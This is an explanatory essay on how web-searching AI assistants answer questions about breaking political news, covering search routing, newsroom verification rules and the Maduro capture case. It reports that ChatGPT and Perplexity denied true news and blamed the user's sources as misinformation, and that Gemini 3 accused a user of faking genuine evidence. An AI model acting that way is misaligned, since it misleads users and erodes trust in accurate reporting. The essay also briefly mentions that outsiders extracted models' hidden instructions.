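# How AI assistants that search the web should handle breaking political news

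## How an assistant answers a question about today's news

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot or AI summary that searches the web and writes its answer from what it finds. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all work this way at least some of the time, as do the short AI-written answers at the top of many search results. Political news is difficult for them because the web may hold only incomplete, partisan or false accounts in the first hours after an event, and the assistant still has to reply.

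Suppose a newspaper reports at 2:00 p.m., citing two unnamed officials, that the interior minister has handed in her resignation. Her spokesman denies it at 2:20. At 3:00, someone asks an assistant, "Has the minister resigned?"

### Training data and the knowledge cutoff

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large collection of text, called its training data. The training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model then stays the same until the company trains it further or replaces it. The cutoff can be long before the events a user asks about. When Wired asked chatbots about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a piece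 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

In training data that predates the news, the interior minister is still in office, or perhaps her predecessor is. Nothing in the model marks this information as out of date. The model also has no clock, so someone has to supply today's date with the question. If a user asks whether the minister has resigned, a model relying on training alone will most likely answer no, which might be correct, but only by luck.

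Without searching the web, a model can sometimes answer questions about today's news through luck and background knowledge. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave commercial chatbots five-option questions about same-day BBC stories, and with web search switched off the models still picked the right option more than half the time. But a question like the one about the minister depends on a single new fact, which background knowledge can't supply. Anything later than the cutoff has to come from outside the model. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches pages and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both.

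### From question to answer

The first step is search routing, the automatic decision whether a question needs a web search or can be answered from training. Companies don't search every time because live search uses computing power and keeps the user waiting. According to CJR, they rely on automated systems that use signals from the prompt and its context, and they do not disclose how those systems work. OpenAI says in its marketing only that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask." The question about the minister seems to need a search, since office-holders change and it is in the present perfect, but it contains no word like "today" or "latest". If the routing goes wrong, the user gets last year's state of affairs presented as current fact, as happened to some people who asked about Maduro.

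If the question does go to search, the model turns it into queries, typically a few short strings such as the minister's name, "resignation" and perhaps the date. It has to fill in what the user left out, such as which country and which minister, from earlier messages or the user's location. A query can also repeat a mistake in the question. If a user asks why the minister resigned when she has not, the model may search for reasons and find pages that assume she did.

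A search index returns candidate pages, usually many more than the model will read, and the system ranks them and keeps a handful. This searching and selecting is called retrieval. The candidates never cover the whole web. Many publishers post a file, robots.txt, that lists what automated collectors should leave alone, and some make licensing deals with AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by two of the researchers behind the BBC test, concludes that legal and commercial arrangements shape the choice of sources as much as engineering does. In the minister's case, the system may have access to a dozen sites that rewrote the story but not to the newspaper that broke it. If the top-ranked page is last month's article about resignation rumours, every later step uses the wrong evidence.

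The model then writes a few sentences based on the two o'clock story, the spokesman's denial and any other sources the ranking selected. It may change a claim by dropping a phrase such as "according to two officials," or it may blend two conflicting accounts into a third that no outlet published.

Some products add citations while writing the answer, and others match finished sentences to pages afterwards. In both cases, the reader sees a link beside a claim, but the link can lead to a real article that does not contain the claim.

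The user reads the output of a whole product, and the language model is only one part of it, which is why Suzgun and colleagues tested the chatbots with their own search, ranking and writing systems switched on. Two products built on the same model can give different answers about the minister if they use different indexes, and one product can give different answers an hour apart. If the answer "No, she remains in office" is wrong, the user cannot tell whether the search never ran, found an old page, or found the denial and accepted it without checking.

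### Chatbots, search summaries and replies in threads

People meet these systems in different places, and the place affects what they ask.

A standalone chatbot is an app or website that people open to ask questions. ChatGPT is by far the most widely used in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT. About a quarter use Gemini, followed by Copilot and Meta AI. Users can ask follow-up questions in the same conversation, which can build on the first answer, including any errors in it.

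AI summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, appear above ordinary search results, usually without the user asking for them. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that Google disables its summaries for certain news queries, particularly about breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of publishers' headlines instead. More contextual searches on the same subject still get a summary. For example, "minister resigns" would probably bring up headlines, while "why is the interior minister under pressure" would probably bring up an AI-written paragraph. These queries are so similar that a reader following the story will move from one kind to the other without noticing.

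Unlike most assistants, some reply inside social media threads. The best-known is Grok on X, where a user tags Grok's account under somebody else's post and the answer appears below as a public reply. Often the whole question is "is this true?", so the premise comes from the post, which may be the rumour itself. Everyone who scrolls through the thread sees the reply, including people who didn't want an AI's view.

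### How many people get news this way

Ten percent of people across 48 markets use chatbots for news each week, according to the latest Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford, which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people. The widely cited figures of 7% overall and 15% among those under 25 are from 2025. Weekly use is now 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in the UK or the US, as the trade publication Press Gazette pointed out.

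Pew's surveys seem to contradict that last point. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots...*, reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes as of August 2026, up from 9% the year before. The two findings may be compatible, because Pew asks how often people get news this way, while the institute counts weekly use and published earlier, in June. The results also vary a lot with the wording of the question. When Pew asked in February what people use chatbots for, 13% said getting news. When Gallup asked in May how much Americans rely on AI tools for news, only 7% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). Most Americans report little or no such use under every wording, with 65% telling Pew they never get news from chatbots and 57% telling Gallup they don't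 use AI for news at all.

For breaking news in particular the chatbot share nearly vanishes. St. Aubin (2026), in *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, gives the results of a December 2025 survey:

| Where US adults go first | All adults | Ages 18–29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred news organisation | 36% | 14% |
| Search engine | 28% | 41% |
| Social media | 19% | 31% |
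| AI chatbots | 1% | 2% |

AI matters more when news breaks than the bottom row suggests, because people counted in the search engine row may also see AI summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes, many of them to learn more about a story or check whether it is true. Neither study measures how many people read an AI-written account of an event in its first hours, and Google's restriction on breaking queries must lower the number, but it is probably well above 1%.

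The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%). A third ask the chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. So many users have already seen a headline when they ask, and it may be wrong. People use chatbots in similar ways for election information, though fewer do so. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for information about the midterms, mainly to look up candidates and check facts.

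More than half of the people who use chatbots for news seem to usually stop reading at the assistant's answer. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the source. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click through.

### Breaking events and the four states of a claim

A breaking event is one whose basic facts reporters and officials are still establishing while people ask about it. A parliamentary vote held an hour ago is already settled if the speaker has read out the count, while other events stay unsettled for weeks. Suzgun and colleagues use the related term "emerging news" for events that unfold within hours or days, where reporting begins incomplete and changes as facts surface. However, each of their test questions had a correct answer in a published BBC article. During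 a breaking event there may be no correct answer to find, and a claim about the event can be in any of four states.

Some things can't be known until more time passes or votes are counted. If the prime minister has not chosen a successor, no search will find the successor's name. On the night of the US presidential election in November 2000, nobody knew who had won Florida, and the television networks named a winner twice and had to retract it both times.

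A claim may also be reported but unconfirmed, meaning that it may well be right but no independent evidence is public yet. The minister's resignation is in this state between two o'clock and twenty past. On 1 May 2011, an aide to the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote on Twitter that he had heard that Osama bin Laden had been killed. President Obama confirmed it a little over an hour later, but readers of the aide's post had no way to check it when it appeared.

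The minister's case changes again when the spokesman denies the claim. An assistant can report the denial, but the denial does not make the claim false. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi entered the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018, Turkish officials told reporters that he had been killed there. Saudi Arabia maintained for more than two weeks that he had left alive, then admitted that he had died inside. Evidence can settle such a dispute, but the party that denies the claim often controls the evidence.

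Evidence cannot settle the fourth sort of question, such as whether the minister should resign or whether the United States was right to seize Maduro. People can agree on every fact about the raid on Caracas and still disagree, because they weigh sovereignty and the removal of an authoritarian ruler differently. Questions that look factual often involve such disputes. Whether the minister was forced out, for example, depends partly on who telephoned whom and partly on what counts as force.

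The term "contested claim" covers the last three states, which call for different answers, so it helps to specify each time which one is meant. A claim can also pass through several states in an afternoon. If the prime minister's office publishes the resignation letter at five o'clock, the minister's departure becomes a settled fact, and people start arguing about whether she should have left sooner. The two o'clock story and the denial are still online at six, and a search may return both ahead of the letter.

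## What newsrooms verify before stating a fact

When a newspaper reports that the interior minister has resigned, a rival newsroom can tell its readers what the newspaper reported, or it can call its own contacts to find out whether she has resigned. Only the calls count as verification, which means checking a claim against evidence independent of whoever made it. Two sources are independent if they didn't get the information from each other or from the same third person. Two officials who both heard about the resignation from the minister's chief of staff count as one source, and so do forty websites that rewrote one article.

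A claim that many outlets repeat can look verified even when it isn't. In March 2026, at least six Taiwanese outlets ran an AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro alone in a cell in Brooklyn, with a story that he shouted at night that he was the president of Venezuela. The picture had first circulated in early January, and people quickly exposed it as fake then, according to *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated 'Maduro in detention' image as real* (2026), a report by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong. Anyone who counted outlets would have thought the picture was well supported, but the outlets' only evidence was the picture itself.

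A claim is plausible if it fits what people already know, but a fake can fit too. After President Trump announced Maduro's capture at 4:21 a.m. on 3 January 2026 (CJR, *When to Publish News of War*, 2026), people expected to see pictures like the one of Maduro between two American agents. A conservative activist's post of one such picture was shared 14,000 times. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that an AI video hobbyist had made the picture. Implausible claims can also be true. The capture itself was hard to believe, and some chatbots told users that it had not happened. Newsrooms can reasonably use plausibility to decide how thoroughly to check a claim, but not as a substitute for checking it.

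### The rules at Reuters, AP and the BBC

The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) sell their reports to other newsrooms, so a mistake by either can appear on hundreds of sites within minutes. Reuters publishes its rules in a handbook, *Standards & Values*. AP's main rulebook is its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), and a companion article, *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, explains the parts on sourcing.

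The BBC's current Editorial Guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025. They moved impartiality ahead of accuracy in the order of topics, as the trade magazine Broadcast reported in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The BBC's *Breaking News*, an older set of instructions for website staff, is more specific about how to handle a breaking story. It is preserved in the evidence to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. The table marks the entries from the older instructions.

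| | Reuters | Associated Press | BBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-hand sourcing | Its own reporter or camera is generally the best source on an event they witnessed | Staff attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself | Staff gather material first-hand where practicable |
| Second source | Two or more are better than one; staff cross-check wherever possible | Anonymous material routinely needs more than one independent source | Two independent sources are the general aim, with exceptions (older instructions) |
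| Anonymous sources | One alone is enough only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation | Only for vital information that AP can't get otherwise, from a reliable source placed to know; a manager approves | The audience learns what the BBC can reveal about the source, and that the allegation is not the BBC's own |
| Images and posts from the public | Nothing whose origin staff can't verify | No quoting of posts whose author's real identity is unknown | Staff must be sure of a picture's origin and authenticity (older instructions) |
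| Suspects | A charge is not a sign of guilt, and the accused gets a chance to respond | No names in minor crime stories | British privacy law usually protects suspects before charge |
| Corrections | Prompt, clear and comprehensive | A wrong social media post comes down, and a note acknowledges the deletion | Quick and clear, giving the error as well as the right version |

None of the three organisations applies a "two-source rule" to everything. The BBC's website staff could run a story on the word of the Press Association, Britain's domestic news agency, but they were to treat details such as a death toll with caution until the BBC had confirmed them. They could also rely on AP alone for a Pentagon statement. BBC guidance from the same collection extends this to AP reports of White House statements, but warns that other single-agency reports need great care and clear attribution. Relying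 on AP alone for official statements seems sound, because an AP reporter in Washington is very unlikely to be wrong about what the Pentagon announced. However, the AP report is not evidence that the announcement is true.

John Daniszewski, writing as AP's standards editor, also warned the agency's staff not to become "mere stenographers". He said they may quote a press release but must check the material and add information from elsewhere, and that the same applies to tweets. The killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis in January 2026 show why this matters. The Minnesota Star Tribune and several national newsrooms went through bystander video frame by frame. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute in Florida, writes that officials had repeatedly given accounts of such events that did not hold up once real video came out.

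Rules on anonymous sources rely on somebody inside the newsroom knowing more than the reader, who sees only a description such as "a senior official". A Reuters reporter must name the source to a supervisor who asks for legitimate editorial reasons, and staff are to weigh the source's track record, position and motive. The Trust Project, a consortium of news organisations, says in its summary *British Broadcasting Corporation* that the BBC's director of editorial policy considers whether an anonymous source is credible and whether the subject of the allegation has had a chance to respond.

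Even a true statement about a suspect can do harm. A report that police are questioning a man about a shooting may be accurate, and he may still go home that evening. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2022, in *Bloomberg v ZXC*, that a person under criminal investigation generally has a reasonable expectation of privacy until charged. AP stopped naming suspects in minor crime briefs, a change it announces on a page headed *Examining AI's impact on journalism*. On corrections, AP's *Social media guidelines* (2024) cover errors of emphasis and tone as well as fact.

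### A photograph from the president's account

The New York Times had to apply rules like these within hours of Maduro's capture. Two photographs spreading online seemed to show him in custody. One had him handcuffed in an aircraft, dressed in white and surrounded by servicemen, and the other had him wearing a blue jacket as agents in camouflage led him away from a plane. The next day, Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, explained why it had published neither.

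The Times could not prove that the pictures were fake. Its staff noticed that the aircraft had two rows of windows, which they did not recognise from any real plane, and that Maduro's clothes differed between the pictures. Nobody knew who had taken either one. According to The Verge Today (2026), Looram wrote that even a remote chance of fakery, combined with the unknown sources and the clothing, was enough to rule them out. The paper therefore did not need to show that an image was false before rejecting it. Detection software helped little. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet*, a newsletter for journalists, quotes Looram as writing that "there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images", and CBS News, which also ran Maduro pictures through detectors, describes the results as sometimes inconsistent or inaccurate.

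Then Trump posted a third picture on his Truth Social account, of Maduro handcuffed and blindfolded aboard the USS Iwo Jima. Technically, it was hardly better than the other two. It was poor quality, had been cropped, and might have been a photograph of a printout or a screen. The Times published it anyway and stated its doubts, because the president had presented it as real, and that was news whether or not the picture was genuine. The paper stated as fact only that Trump had posted the image, which it could check.

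The art historian Stephen Eisenman pointed out a weakness in this reasoning in CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026). If a leader's endorsement makes a picture publishable, a leader who lies can get a fake into the newspaper. Eisenman still thought the decision reasonable, given the interest in the subject, and by all accounts the photograph is authentic. He objected more to the silence about what it showed, a prisoner deprived of sight and hearing. Both complaints seem fair. Publishing on these grounds is defensible only if the caveat stays with the picture, and a caveat is easy to lose when someone copies or summarises the page.

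Later evidence was stronger than anything the Times had on the first day. PolitiFact found uncropped copies of the picture the activist had shared and used Google's Gemini to confirm that they contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add. The absence of a watermark would not have shown that the picture was real, since it may have come from another company's tool. By 5 January the picture's maker had also boasted on X that his AI photo had gone viral worldwide.

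### The Gaza hospital headlines

On 17 October 2023 an explosion killed people at the al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City. The New York Times led its home page with the news in large type. Poynter (2023) gives the headline as "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says", while McLaughlin, in *New York Times Says in Editors' Note It 'Relied Too Heavily'*, gives the first version as "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". Israel soon denied responsibility and blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The top of the Times website reflected the dispute within two hours, according to the editors' note quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel war*.

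The Times's editors criticized its early coverage even though both versions of the headline had named their source. In a note published six days after the explosion, they wrote that the coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas", which runs the ministry, and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify those claims. They also faulted the prominence of the claims in the headline, the news alert and social media posts.

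Attribution means saying who makes a claim and where readers can check it. The Times said who made the claim but not that it was unverified, and it put the accusation first and the source last. The headline also combined three claims: that there had been an explosion, that an Israeli weapon had caused it, and that 500 people were dead. Only the first was established that afternoon. Many people read only the headline, and the UK press code explicitly applies its duty of accuracy to headlines (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, *The Code in full*).

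Poynter reports that American, British and French intelligence services later concluded that the projectile had probably come from inside Gaza. Video analyses by AP, CNN and the Wall Street Journal supported that view. But the Times found that one much-cited clip of a missile in the sky probably showed something else. The ministry put the number of dead at 471, while US intelligence estimated between 100 and 300.

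Reuters, AP, the BBC, CNN and the Washington Post had also carried versions of the first claim. So every organisation in the table above made roughly the same mistake on the same day, even though its rules were in force. By the time they corrected their reports, the king of Jordan had cancelled a meeting with President Biden and crowds had attacked embassies. It's hard to say how much of that the headlines caused, because people in the region were also hearing the accusation directly from Palestinian officials and Arab broadcasters.

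### How long rumours take to resolve

Two hours is quick for settling a rumour. The best-known measurements of how long it takes are in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016). Journalists on the research team followed nine news events on Twitter as they happened, including the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris and the Germanwings crash. They picked out 330 conversations that began with a widely shared rumour, 4,842 tweets in all, and marked the tweet that settled each rumour, if any did.

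The researchers found that 159 of the rumours were true and 68 were false, while 103 were still unverified when they stopped. The true ones took a median of about two hours to resolve, and the false ones more than fourteen. The difference makes sense because one official statement or good photograph can confirm that something happened, while showing that it did not happen usually means ruling out many possibilities.

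People on Twitter tended to support a rumour whether or not it later proved true. News organisations sounded certain in their tweets and often pointed to evidence, yet some of them started rumours that turned out to be false.

These medians cover only the rumours that somebody settled, so they understate the usual wait. The sample is also a decade old, comes from a single platform, leans towards violent emergencies and predates convincing AI images. About half of the true rumours were still unconfirmed at two hours, so a lack of confirmation at that point means little. By evening, most of the true ones had been confirmed, while more than half of the false ones had not been debunked. A rumour still unconfirmed after ten hours is therefore less likely to be true than it was at the start, though with 103 cases unresolved nobody can say by how much.

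### One claim at one hour, six hours and two days

Suppose the governor of a border region posts that a missile from the neighbouring country has hit the regional assembly and killed 40 people.

An hour later, a newsroom in the capital has two videos of smoke over the building. Its staff have matched the clock tower and street layout to satellite pictures and found no earlier copies of the videos. Eleven outlets are reporting 40 dead, all citing the governor's post. The neighbouring government has not replied to questions. The newsroom could print: "An explosion damaged the regional assembly on Tuesday morning; the governor blamed a missile from across the border and said 40 people had died, claims that nobody has independently confirmed."

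Six hours in, a reporter has reached the site and seen that the east wing has collapsed. The director of the main hospital, speaking on the record, has counted 12 bodies. The neighbouring government now says that one of the region's own air-defence missiles fell on the building. The newsroom can now report the deaths more firmly and the cause more evenly: "The explosion killed at least 12 people, according to the director of the hospital that received the bodies, and each government blames the other." It still doesn't state as fact that a missile was involved, because although both governments now say so, each has its own reason to.

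After two days the newsroom has checked a list of 17 names with families. Two weapons specialists, working separately, have examined the reporter's close-up photographs of the fragments, and both identify a missile that only the neighbouring army is known to use. The sentence becomes: "A missile killed at least 17 people at the regional assembly on Tuesday, and two weapons specialists identified it as a type that only the neighbouring army is known to use; the neighbouring government denies firing it."

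The governor was probably right about the missile and wrong about the death toll, and early claims are often mixed in this way. It is still unknown whether the army was aiming at the assembly, so a careful editor would cut the word "targeted". If a newsroom had printed the governor's whole claim as fact at ten o'clock, it would have named the right culprit only by luck, and its readers would have gone on believing that 40 people died.

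### Should assistants follow the same rules?

The argument that AI assistants should follow newsroom rules rests on three premises, each partly true: the rules protect readers who can't check a claim for themselves, someone who asks an assistant about an explosion is such a reader, and an assistant can follow the rules.

The rules protect readers, but less reliably than their wording suggests, as the hospital headlines showed. No study compares the error rates of newsrooms with and without such rules. The better evidence for them is that the Times' editors could later identify their mistake, which was not being explicit enough about what the paper could verify. Reuters already asks its staff to be explicit about what they don't know. Some other rules serve purposes that an assistant doesn't share, such as keeping a promise to a confidential source.

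The reader's position is similar too, but the timing is different. Reuters tells its journalists that it is better to be late than wrong, and a newsroom can delay a story without anyone noticing. An assistant has to reply as soon as it is asked, even if only to say that nobody knows yet. A newsroom can also leave out a rumour to avoid spreading it, but a person asking an assistant has often heard the rumour already, and saying nothing about it doesn't help them judge it. The nearest precedent is Reuters' rule for rumours that move financial markets, which requires its journalists to explain why prices are moving while they try to verify or refute the rumour. An assistant could similarly acknowledge that a claim is circulating and describe the evidence so far.

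Mistakes are harder to correct in an assistant's answers than in a news story. A newsroom can fix its page and add a note, which anyone who returns will see. An assistant's wrong answer is in one person's chat history, perhaps worded slightly differently from the one someone else received, and most users will never open that conversation again. The company may not know which answers were wrong. This is a reason to be more cautious in the first answer and to include the time of the latest evidence.

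The claim that assistants can follow the rules is the weakest part of the argument. An assistant can't phone the hospital director, inspect the east wing in person, or weigh the motives of "two officials" whose names it doesn't know. It also has no editor to approve a sensitive answer. A company can have a second model review the draft, which might catch a missing "according to", but that model would read the same pages and add no independent evidence.

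An assistant can read the governor's post, the neighbouring ministry's denial and the local hospital's statement in their original languages within seconds, which few newsrooms can do. It can also compare fifty reports and work out that they all come from one. If the Taiwanese editors had asked where the picture of Maduro in his cell came from, a competent search could have turned up the January debunkings. This is an advantage only if the assistant looks for common origins. An assistant that treats agreement as confirmation would have found eleven reports of 40 deaths in the first hour and been more confident in that figure than the governor's post justified.

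An AI assistant can follow newsrooms' rules about wording almost unchanged. It can separate an explosion from its cause, say who is making each claim, note when a claim is unconfirmed, and avoid treating an arrest as proof of guilt. It mostly cannot follow their rules about gathering evidence, which limits what it should state in its own voice. If no newsroom with a reporter at the scene has established who fired a missile, an assistant that has only read the news reports has not established it either.

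Documents are the main exception, because an assistant can read them directly. The minister's signed letter on the prime minister's website is good evidence that she has resigned, and no journalist needs to confirm it. The governor's post is also an authentic document from an official account, but it establishes only what the governor claimed.

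## Knowing when events have moved on

An answer is timely if it describes events as they stand when someone asks. If at three o'clock there is a claim that the interior minister has resigned, and a denial, a timely answer reports both. If the prime minister's website publishes her resignation letter at five, the same answer is out of date at six, although it was accurate at three.

Choosing the newest page is a poor way to get current information. At six o'clock, the newest page about the minister may be a rewrite of the two o'clock story. In the first hours of an event, the newest page is also likely to be the least checked. After Trump announced Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026, the newest material online included AI-generated fakes of the arrest. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, exposed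 some of them and noted that the US administration had released no official picture of him in custody. That note was out of date once Trump posted a photograph of Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima.

Dates can sway the language models that some search systems use to rank results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, giving the most recent date to the passage ranked last, and had the models rank them again. All seven moved recent-looking passages up, in one case by 95 places. The models are old (GPT-4o was among the newest), and the invented dates went back to 1926, a much wider range than a news search would return. But some websites already change a page's "last updated" date after fixing a typo, and a ranking system with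 this bias would rank those pages higher.

A better method is to look for the latest development relevant to the question, then for the best evidence of it. The minister's letter, published at five, should count for more than an article from half past five that does not reflect it.

### The morning of 3 January

A little before 9 a.m. in New York, more than four hours after Trump's announcement, Wired asked four assistants why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, and added Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

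ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that the user had mixed up real events with sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Wired asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, to explain the failures. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, he writes that Claude and Gemini handled the news correctly, and that accurate reports were already available when Wired questioned the chatbots.

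The assistants could have given a good answer without being certain. They could have replied that Trump had announced the capture at 4:21 a.m. and given his stated reasons. They could also have questioned the word "invade", since people disagree about whether a raid of a few hours is an invasion. Assistants are supposed to notice when a question contains a false premise, but ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a premise that was true.

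### Why two assistants denied it

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. They argued in CJR that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model within two days, so the fault lay in search routing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) supports the point about retraining, reporting that the vast majority of companies leave a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged after release.

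The two disputed explanations are compatible. Routing left the model without fresh information, so its answer reflected only what it had learned before its cutoff. The Tow Center is right that only the routing is a fault in the product, since every chatbot has a cutoff and OpenAI advertises search as the remedy.

However, one correct answer two days later can't show what went wrong that morning. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did, found the problem gone, and concluded that OpenAI had "apparently" patched it by hand. In an article last updated on 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture, and most of the answers were accurate. OpenAI may have stepped in, or the surge in headlines and queries may have made the routing system more likely to search. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without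 OpenAI's records.

The wording of the question may also have mattered, since it is in the past tense and contains no word like "today". "Why did the US invade Panama and capture its leader, Manuel Noriega?" has the same form, but a model can answer it from training because the events are more than three decades old. The only sign that the original question needs a search is that the model has no record of the event. A missing record can mean that the event didn't happen or that it happened after the training cutoff, but ChatGPT answered as though only the first were possible.

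Perplexity seems to have failed for a different reason. Its answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so it was working from fairly recent information. A spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore given it fewer computing resources, which CJR says could have led to an answer from stale data. If that is what happened, the weakness is in the design, because a filter that looks for questions resembling hoaxes will tend to flag legitimate questions when something extraordinary happens, which is when many people will be asking.

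### Denials that blame the user

Perplexity also told Wired that any sensational claims Wired was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR objected to this more than to the outdated fact. If an assistant says only that Maduro is president, the user can compare that with the morning's headlines and see that one of them is wrong. If it adds that the headlines are probably misinformation, it gives the user a reason to distrust the accurate source. This is CJR's opinion, and nobody has measured how many people such answers persuade. The worry is still reasonable, because many people ask chatbots whether a source is reliable.

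Showing the model evidence does not always help. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts a test of Google's Gemini 3 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy before its 2025 release. The model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it accused him of making them with AI and listed the supposed giveaways, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date once it had live information. This was an informal test by one person, but it shows how the suspicion that protects against forgeries can also lead a model to reject genuine reports.

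Later searches may also find a wrong denial repeated on the web. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* describes Wired's article as a test with "a fabricated scenario", as if ChatGPT had correctly spotted a false premise when it denied the capture. An assistant that retrieved this page would have a source for the claim that the capture never happened.

### How often models search

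Assistants differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real users to four models through the companies' developer interfaces, which let software use a model without the consumer app.

| Model | Searches on the same 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 |
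| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |

Part of the variation comes from written instructions. Outsiders have extracted the hidden instructions of several OpenAI models, and Amani and colleagues gave some models the search rules of others. An older model, o4-mini, searched on 634 prompts under its own rules and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts under its own rules and only 169 under o4-mini's, so training seems to matter more than instructions.

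More searching did not always produce better answers. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 on the prompts where it had chosen to search, while Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. However, most of these prompts were not about breaking news, and another model graded the answers.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) ran a test closer to the minister's case. They wrote 200 questions about facts from articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the cutoffs of the models they tested, and mixed them with 200 general knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions, but was right 38 of the 39 times it did.

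Even the two models that were good at searching scored higher when a question included a time cue, such as "recent" or a year. A model gained a point for searching and answering correctly, and usually lost one for failing to search. The two models averaged about 0.84 points on questions with a time cue and less than 0.6 on those without. The researchers noticed this afterwards and did not test it by rewording the same questions, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Still, neither "Has the minister resigned?" nor Wired's question includes a time cue.

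How quickly an answer goes out of date also depends on circumstances. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate is stable. The answer to who governs Venezuela had been the same since 2013, so a routing system that relied on that history would probably have answered without searching. On 3 January, the answer needed checking every hour. To catch such a change, the system needs a signal from outside the model, such as a sudden rise in headlines about a person named in the question. Google evidently has such a signal, because it withholds its AI summaries on some breaking stories.

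The usual objections to searching every time are cost and delay, and many questions don't need a search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a GPT model with optional search never used it on simple factual questions and got all of them right. On time-sensitive queries, however, the same model scored 51% for coverage, while a GPT version built for search scored 72%.

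The case for searching by default is strong for questions about people in office. In *Look It Up*, since updated with tests from August 2026, Kale (2025) asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 288 questions, such as who now holds a post, whose answers had changed after every model's cutoff. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and were wrong whenever they didn't search. The searches cost roughly a cent per question at the companies' list prices. That adds up over millions of users, but a company could limit default searching to questions about named politicians, governments and elections.

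Even with search, no model answered more than 72% of Kale's questions correctly. Most failures after a search came from badly worded queries or from outdated or otherwise inadequate pages.

### What the companies tell their models

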